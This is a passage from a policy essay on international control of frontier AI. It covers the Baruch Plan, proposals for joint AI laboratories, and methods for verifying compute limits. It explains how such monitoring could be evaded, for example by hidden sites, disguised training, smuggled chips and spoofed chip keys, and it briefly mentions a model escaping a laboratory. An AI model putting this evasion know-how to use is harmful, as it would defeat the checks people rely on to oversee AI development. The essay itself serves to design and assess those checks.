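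But p would rise as the leader's AI improved and the advantage began to look real, so the same assurances could become too weak just when they mattered most. This favours agreeing on terms early, while neither side is sure who will win.

### Sabotage, shares in the benefits, guarantors and stages

The historical cases also suggest other terms for an AI settlement, though this is an inference. The parties might promise not to sabotage each other's data centres. A state that expected an attack would be reluctant to reveal its sites, as Iran has been since the bombing of its nuclear plants. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January. An AI version would be harder to accept, because some states may see sabotage as their last defence against a rival's breakout. The promise might therefore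 apply only while inspectors could confirm that the other side was keeping its limits.

The losing side would also need a share of what the winner gained. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. An alternative is guaranteed access, as in the Coal and Steel Community, whose members could buy coal and steel without discrimination by nationality. Chinese hospitals and factories might have a right to use American AI at the price American customers pay, though Washington could still switch off their access. According to an article in Lawfare, copying a finished model costs nothing, so a leader could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its best one. But a promise to share would be easy to break, which is one argument for building the model in a joint laboratory.

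Neither the United States nor China has a patron that could do what the United States did for Egypt and Israel. It supplied both countries with weapons and money, and it could withhold them. Third countries could still hold assets in escrow or staff an inspection force. The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in the Sinai shows that two rivals can set up such a force without the UN Security Council, where a veto might block it.

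A settlement could also proceed in stages, as the withdrawal from the Sinai did. China might declare its AI chips and admit inspectors, and the United States might then allow some chip sales. Suppose that at each stage, each side gives up something it values at 6 and the other values at 10. A side that withholds its concession keeps the 6 but loses a net gain of 4 at every later stage, so it does better to keep its word until the last two stages and then cheat. A rival that foresees this has reason to cheat earlier, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first stage and make the deal collapse.

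This danger was smaller for Egypt and Israel because American aid and the benefits of peace continued after the withdrawal. An AI settlement would likewise need benefits with no fixed end, and it would need to keep either side from gaining a decisive advantage between stages. Israel could have sent its army back into the Sinai if Egypt had broken the treaty, but a state facing a dominant AI power might have no similar remedy.

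## International ownership: the Baruch Plan and the joint AI laboratory

International ownership transfers a dangerous technology from national governments to a body they run together. It goes further than the European Coal and Steel Community, which regulated mines and mills but left them with their owners. The United States proposed international ownership of nuclear technology in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, but the Soviet Union would not accept the plan. Several proposals for AI revive parts of the idea.

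### Why ownership seemed better than inspection

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. The US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, what the United States should propose there. Historians call their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the official who oversaw it and the consultants' chairman. The report rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they complied.

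Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out the purpose of plants that were legal. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that able scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. Each country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

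The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything dangerous.

| Only the Authority | Open to states and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors, under licence |
| Making and separating plutonium | Power reactors using "denatured" fuel, under licence |
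| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anybody else's mine would be a violation, whatever the owner intended. Inspectors would not have to trace all the ore, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. The Authority's staff would also know the technology well enough to notice new routes to a bomb.

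The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against their host countries. They also accepted that the plan would end the American monopoly, which they expected to disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

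The weak point in the list of safe activities was denaturing, which meant mixing the fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, and they guessed that turning the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs might take two or three years. A State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), shows that public doubts led General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, to convene scientists on the subject within two weeks of the report's publication. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that later experience did not bear out the consultants' hopes for denaturing.

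### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their proposal before presenting it on 14 June 1946. His version left mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's supervision. Its first step was a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources.

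Baruch's best-known changes concerned enforcement. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive), and his plan left open the possibility of an atomic attack on a violator. It would also have removed the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members in atomic matters. In a cable home, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the Australian minister Evatt quoted the key line, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

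Removing the veto would have achieved little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, without the Security Council's permission. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause removing the veto "unrealistic". But Baruch had told the American public that removing it was crucial, which made it hard for him to compromise.

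### Who would act first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival treaty five days later. It would have required countries to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and, within six, pass laws to punish violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko later explained that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. The Soviet Union would have kept its veto there, however. Gromyko also said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

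Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs at the end of the process, while Gromyko wanted it to do so at the beginning. Wallace compared Baruch's sequence to a card game in which the United States asked to see the Soviet Union's only two cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Those cards were American ignorance of Soviet uranium supplies and of Soviet scientific progress. A survey could also have identified targets for American bombers. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have disarmed before it knew whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

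The United States was also in a weaker bargaining position than almost anyone knew. It had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, while one of its own military plans assumed 196, and revealing the true number would itself have been a concession.

On 30 December the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

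### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. After Hiroshima, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, comes with a similar assessment: Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

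American support was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and believed the Soviet Union was many years from building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Transparency also conflicted with security, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival.

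Others emphasise a single cause for the plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Hatz reports another view, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The second explanation fits later events better. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors outside its missile plant at Votkinsk. This was a serious intrusion on its sovereignty, but by then it had thousands of warheads, so inspectors could not leave it defenceless. Zaidi and Dafoe also list equal military power among the changes that might have made a deal possible in 1946, but they caution that this is one case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

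The consultants were also too pessimistic about inspection. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has never owned the world's nuclear plants, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. But Iraq and North Korea used national nuclear programmes as a route towards a bomb, roughly as the consultants had feared.

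### A monopoly on advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority: one secure laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

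MAGIC's scientists would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded. Members would share the results, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments.

The consultants' best argument also applies to the ban. Inspectors would not have to judge whether an outside developer meant well, because any training run above the limit would be illegal. But the limit is so low that they would have to watch fairly small data centres as well as giant ones. At the chip speed assumed in the first section, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit further as algorithms improve.

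The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in 1946. MAGIC's members would therefore have to shut down their own companies' most valuable projects. They would also have to deal with countries that refused to join. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot wanted to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants.

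### A "CERN for AI"

Twelve European countries founded CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. The laboratory's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. CERN's physicists helped discover the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted decades earlier, and a computer scientist there invented the World Wide Web.

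CERN is good evidence that governments can run expensive science together for decades, but not that they would hand over a military advantage. It never controlled a weapon, and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 while it was a member. Nor did CERN stop anyone from building a rival accelerator. The United States ran one near Chicago until 2011. Hausenloy and colleagues go too far when they cite CERN's exclusive control of its accelerators as a precedent for MAGIC.

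People use "CERN for AI" for several plans. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the phrase in 2025 for a partnership with companies to build large computing centres in Europe. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a model for joint research on AI safety. These plans pool money, chips and scientists but leave everyone else free to train models. A laboratory devoted to safety could help all developers if companies gave it access to their best models. One that built its own frontier models might become another competitor in the race.

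Belfield proposes a project that falls between these two designs, in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would train frontier models together. Over time the project would absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries, but until it reached them, China would face a larger rival.

### A joint US-China laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two main rivals build frontier AI together. They suggest merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the new laboratory to keep it ahead of every other developer. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

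They prefer a joint laboratory to a promise to share models, because either country could break that promise by keeping its best model secret. If the joint laboratory is always the best in the world, both countries know they have the best model. The table compares the three designs.

| | MAGIC | "CERN for AI" | Joint US-China laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | The consortium | The laboratory or its members, depending on the plan | The merged laboratory, with a version for each country |
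| Who may train outside | Nobody above 10^24 FLOP | Anyone | Anyone |
| How it keeps secrets | Isolated computers, vetted staff, separate teams | Publishes by default, if it follows CERN | Shares ideas between the two countries, with no detailed plan for keeping others out |
| How members share gains | Equitable distribution of discoveries and profits | Shared research and computing | Both get the model and about half the compute for running it |

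The joint laboratory would still need inspectors. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2, and each gives the same share, s, to the laboratory. The United States could secretly use the rest for its own project. The laboratory would have more compute than that project only if 12s is greater than 10(1 − s), so s would have to be above 45%. The American project could also copy the laboratory's methods and add its own. If that made each of its chips twice as productive as the laboratory's, s would have to exceed 62%. China would want proof that the United States had declared all its chips and was contributing enough.

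### Would the leader give up its advantage?

The two countries would also come into conflict over compute for running AI models. In the same example, suppose each gave half its chips to the laboratory for training. The United States would have 5 units left and China 1. Splitting these equally would give each country 3, so the United States would lose two-fifths of its remaining compute. American companies and hospitals could lose chips as a result, so the United States would sacrifice more than "a shot at ruling the world", which Goldstein and Salib say is all that peace would require it to give up.

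The consultants replied in 1946 that the American monopoly would not last. The Soviet Union proved them right by testing a bomb about four years after Hiroshima. The same argument has some force for AI because China's best public models are only months behind, but it would not persuade an American government that expected AI to speed up AI research and widen the American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little strategic benefit once a country can be sure of retaliating, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. The leader in AI may therefore always see a reason to stay ahead.

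The leader would gain a lower risk of war and disaster. A rival that fell behind would have less reason to attack first, and the laboratory could spend more time on safety. These benefits are large for a government that fears losing control of AI, but much smaller for one that mainly fears China.

### Concentration of power

A laboratory with the only superintelligence might become more powerful than the governments that created it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a joint AI megaproject as one use of compute controls, but warns that such controls can concentrate power.

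Voting rules could help, although each has a weakness. If a majority can decide how to use the AI, it can turn the AI against the minority. The Soviet Union feared this in 1946, when a physicist advising its delegation predicted that any control agency would really be American. The Soviet Union was then on the losing side of a ten-to-none vote. Giving every member a veto would let any member block action against its own violations.

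A better rule might require broad agreement to start a training run but let a few members stop one. Sastry and colleagues mention a technical counterpart, multiparty control, which would let several parties decide together whether a risky run goes ahead. Such a rule would make it harder for one government to misuse the laboratory. It would offer less protection against staff who secretly built loyalties of their own into a model, or against a model that escaped. Members might also threaten to stop work to win unrelated concessions.

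Hausenloy and colleagues suggest dividing MAGIC into a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. This would allow more approaches to safety but make secrets harder to protect. A joint US-China laboratory would prevent either country from dominating the other, but every other country would face the two together and have no vote.

### Theft

MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide scientists into separate teams and monitor their private lives. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, kept its purpose secret while employing about 130,000 people at its peak.

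That example also counts against them. The project kept its secret from the public, but the British physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed information to the Soviet Union. Hatz describes a study in which Toby Ord concludes that important AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

An international laboratory would be harder to protect because it would employ citizens of rival countries. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably protect itself against criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone governments. Theft between the United States and China would matter less in a joint laboratory, since both would already have the model, but they would still need to keep it from everyone else. MAGIC's safety research could also be dangerous if stolen, because a method that makes a small model more capable might do the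 same for a large one.

### When a member leaves

Countries can leave CERN without endangering anyone. Spain gained no weapon when it left in 1969, and it rejoined in 1983. A country that left a joint AI laboratory might take a copy of the laboratory's best model and scientists who knew how to build the next one. MAGIC's staff would sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere, but no court could enforce those agreements against a government that wanted the staff's help.

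Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which would keep the chips out of the great powers' territory. But a single site would be a tempting target. The 1946 plan would have spread the plants among nations so that none gained much by seizing one. Spreading AI data centres would preserve a similar balance, but it would give every large member the means to start a race.

If China or the United States left a joint laboratory, neither would start far behind, since both would have the latest model. But the race would resume with little warning and with more powerful AI than before. The consultants expected a country to need two or three years to make a few bombs from a power reactor's fuel. A country that already had the latest model and enough chips could begin training the next one within days.

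## How limits on AI development could be verified

A ceiling on chips, a ban on large training runs and a joint laboratory would all require governments to know what other countries' chips are doing. Inspectors would need to find out how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they are running, and whether anyone is hiding more. Each answer depends on the others. For example, inspectors cannot tell that 50,000 chips are missing from a country's data centres unless they know how many it has bought.

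Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Buyers may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
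| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the work | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

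Baker and colleagues think that any one layer could verify compliance if it were complete, and that several together would catch violations that individual layers missed. Governments could start soonest with the layers that rely on people. Until engineers do much more work on the hardware, a determined state could probably get around it.

### Counting the chips

A count of advanced chips could start with the few companies in their supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare these companies' records, much as nuclear inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. If the memory makers shipped enough for 1 million chips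 and the chip designers reported selling 900,000, the companies would have to explain the difference.

The technical version is a register that identifies each chip by a secret key built into it and records its movement from the factory to a data centre. Once the register covered every new chip, inspectors would only have to find the older ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret today, because such a plant is too large and complex.

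The records for older chips are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them. Chinese owners held another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further tracing would probably still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

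Smuggling explains part of this gap. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that a cloud company in Singapore had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates export paperwork as a weak check on its own, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Chips also pass through many small resellers, so the paper trail often ends before they reach a data centre.

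### Checking where the chips are

The simplest way to check where chips are is to visit the data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as "currently deployable" but labour-intensive, and notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Visits can also fail if inspectors look only at the labels. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers had already shipped the servers to China and filled a site with non-working copies bearing serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check their hosts' identities and confirm that the equipment works.

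After the first count, inspectors could seal the racks and watch the doors with cameras, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin this immediately if they let foreign inspectors in. Inspectors would need to guard against AI-generated video, for example by placing each camera in view of another and asking staff to do something unexpected on screen.

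Avellar and Grunewald also suggest ordering owners to send in randomly chosen chips. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver each one to a nearby office, which for American export controls might be an embassy. If a company had secretly moved 10% of its chips abroad, requests for 30 chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had moved only 1%, the chance would be 26%. The requests would add little to owners' work, because data centres already remove chips that fail, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study.

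The technical alternative is to measure how quickly a chip responds. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip might be far away or the network congested.

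Avellar and Grunewald estimate that this system would cost less than $1 million for developing the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for running the servers. Nvidia is already developing a version for its newer chips. The main American industry group, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed law "potentially infeasible". But a sponsor of the bill, Representative Bill Foster, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

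*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a location check, and somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. CSET would therefore use the system mainly to generate leads for physical inspections.

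All these proposals concern American export controls. An agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese-made chips, and Beijing would be unlikely to let its chips report to an American company's servers. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, and a treaty could give that job to an organisation that both countries approve.

### Checking what the chips are running

Knowing where a country's chips are reveals what it could do with them, but not how it is using them. The most direct way to find out is to put inspectors inside the laboratories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read but not change internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. The companies already keep detailed logs of which jobs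 use their chips. Inspectors could start with the largest jobs, question the engineers who ran them, and use AI to search the rest.

This would make it hard to run a large forbidden project inside an inspected laboratory. But the company writes the logs, so inspectors would need a way to check that they are complete. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, *compute accounting*. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator can prove what its chips did for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain. At the speed assumed in the first section, that is enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so two such months would allow a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The missing hours might be harmless idle time or a violation, an ambiguity that also arises when a nuclear plant cannot account for some of its plutonium.

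A company could show what its chips did by letting inspectors repeat a sample of the work. During training, the company regularly saves a snapshot of the model. It could immediately give inspectors a *digital fingerprint* of each snapshot, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot later. Inspectors would then choose some stretches of training at random and rerun them with the declared data and code. If rerunning a stretch from one snapshot produced the next, the company had probably declared that stretch honestly.

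Inspectors who check a job by recomputing it would have to accept small differences in the results, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. An operator might also design a job to pass the test while serving another purpose. The inspectors also need a computer that neither side can use to steal the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose building a data centre for this purpose, possibly in a neutral country, and letting both sides verify its hardware.

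Network monitoring could show whether a data centre's operator has left something out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between the data centre and the outside world, where devices could fingerprint all the traffic. The operator would then find it difficult to give a false account of that traffic later.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow one to the outside. Chips that answer customers mostly exchange text with the outside, while chips that train a large model together must constantly share updates to it. For a model of a trillion numbers stored in two bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes. A link that carries 1 megabyte a second can transmit more than 100,000 words a second but would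 take 23 days to send that update. This method requires physical access but no access to the company's code. However, developers are learning to train with less communication, so inspectors might have to keep tightening the limit.

Electrical sensors are even less intrusive. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

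At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but nobody has shown that this works at such a scale. Kimpson's model was tiny, with 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors record the permitted patterns, the software can miss later violations without any sign of a fault. Kimpson also describes two other trials from 2026, in which software learned to recognise training from examples. They reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways.

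Chips might eventually keep their own records, which could leave the smallest margin of error. A less ambitious option would attach a separate secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Chinese and American operators might still suspect that a device designed in the other country contained a backdoor.

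Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Much of a model's training now consists of practice tasks, and generating the model's attempts at them takes much the same work from a chip as running the model for customers. A verification system that detects only traditional training could therefore miss an important source of new capabilities. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover this later stage of training and the use of finished models.

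### Searching for hidden sites

None of these methods works at a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Ten thousand H100-equivalents, each running at 40% of 10^15 FLOP a second, together perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. They would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and one of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. The table extends this calculation to other sizes, assuming roughly 1 kilowatt per chip.

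| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

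Electricity records are also better for finding large data centres than small ones. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could check each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

A treaty's compute limit determines how small a site inspectors must be able to find. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have months to find a site with 10,000 chips before it completed a forbidden run. With MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could complete one in three days, less than the five days that can pass between notice and entry in a chemical weapons inspection.

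A state could also disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if it did, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But several small sites can work together on one training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore rely mainly on tracking chips, because a country must obtain chips before it can fill a secret data centre.

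The weak point in that approach is the million or so chips that remain unaccounted for. If they were all equivalent to H100s and one country gathered them, it could use them to perform 10^26 FLOP in three days. This is unlikely, because the chips are probably scattered among many owners and a site that held them all would need about a gigawatt of power. But a tenth of them could still do the same computation within a month.

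Insiders might reveal secret projects that satellites miss. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it that year. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. But loyalty or fear can keep much larger groups quiet. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 16 years before its first senior defector reached the West.

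Harack and colleagues note that proving a negative is harder than proving a positive, because one hidden site is enough to show a violation, but no number of clean inspections can show that there are no violations. The parties would have to agree in advance how much doubt they could accept, and they could accept more if they had longer to respond to a violation.

### Research that needs few chips

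A country might also obey every limit on large training runs while looking for better algorithms. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP is a thousandth the size of a run that MAGIC would ban, and the 100 chips in a single container could finish it in about seven hours. If the experiment led to a method that made training ten times as efficient, the country could later do far more with its permitted chips or leave the agreement with a head start.

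*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to verify limits on such research, and acknowledges that this work could also help evaders. Chip counts help little here, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on people. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors inside a laboratory could enforce a ban on AI systems that do research by themselves, for instance by restricting how long they may work unsupervised. This could work in the known laboratories, but a small group elsewhere could continue unnoticed. As AI takes over more of the research, there will also be fewer human researchers who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers.

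### Inspection without giving away secrets

The trade-off between transparency and security is most severe inside an AI laboratory. An inspector who can read a company's code can learn how to build its models, and managed access cannot hide secrets stored on the computers being inspected.

AI Frontiers replies that the inspectors would learn little that spies could not already obtain, because employees move between companies and discuss their discoveries on internal networks that hackers can attack. This is a reasonable point about research ideas but less convincing about model weights or military work, because a government that knows its defences are imperfect still has good reason not to let a rival's inspectors in.

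Harack and colleagues try to avoid this choice. They would install simple monitoring devices in each data centre and send protected records to the jointly verified data centre. An agreed program there would examine the records and report only whether the operator had followed the rules. Each side would still have to trust the devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a demanding auditing standard that includes destroying samples of the hardware to examine them, but reports that the standard's designers consider its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

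Military uses are the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues design their system to cover even the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies. They recommend keeping AI computers away from other sensitive sites where possible, so that an inspector could visit the computers without seeing, for example, a missile base. They are much less optimistic about rules on AI inside weapons such as drones, and expect only limited verification of those rules even after five years of serious effort.

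### How long preparation would take

The surveys differ widely on how soon verification could begin. AI Frontiers says verification could start now, without new technology. Scher and Thiergart think that the great majority of the methods they examined need years of research, but that greater physical access can often replace the missing technology. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date and say only that the hardware layers need significant progress.

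Much of this disagreement is about access. AI Frontiers assumes governments will open their laboratories to a rival, while Harack and colleagues assume governments will insist on protecting their secrets. The surveys also cover different tasks, and counting chips is much easier than checking calculations. The table lists their estimates.

| Question | Low-technology method | Technical method |
|---|---|---|
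| How many chips? | Company records: available now, but incomplete | Register of chips: about a year for American exports |
| Where are they? | Visits, seals and cameras: available now, with access | Response times: about a year for American exports |
| What are they running? | Inspectors in laboratories: available now, with full access | Recomputation, network taps and sensors: small trials in 2026, probably years from reliable use against a hostile state |
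| Are any hidden? | Whistleblowers and electricity records: available now, with uncertain results | Satellites: available now for undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts |

Governments that were frightened enough could therefore begin with inspectors and chip counts and add less intrusive technology later. Russia and the United States similarly moved toward less intrusive verification when New START dropped the monitors at factory gates. But if a government refuses to admit inspectors until the technology can protect its secrets, verification would have to wait, and more chips would go into use each year without a reliable record.

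Some of the technology is now in trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by the engineering company Amodo in August 2026, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which is valuable because both companies have a commercial interest in the field. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, but a large data centre may have hundreds of thousands.

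In November 2026, Chinese and Western scholars published a joint paper in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) comparing verification by human oversight, by technical proof and through infrastructure. They say that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Their emphasis on joint development is sensible because each government is more likely to trust a monitoring device that its own engineers have helped design and tried to break.

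## A drafted halt: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

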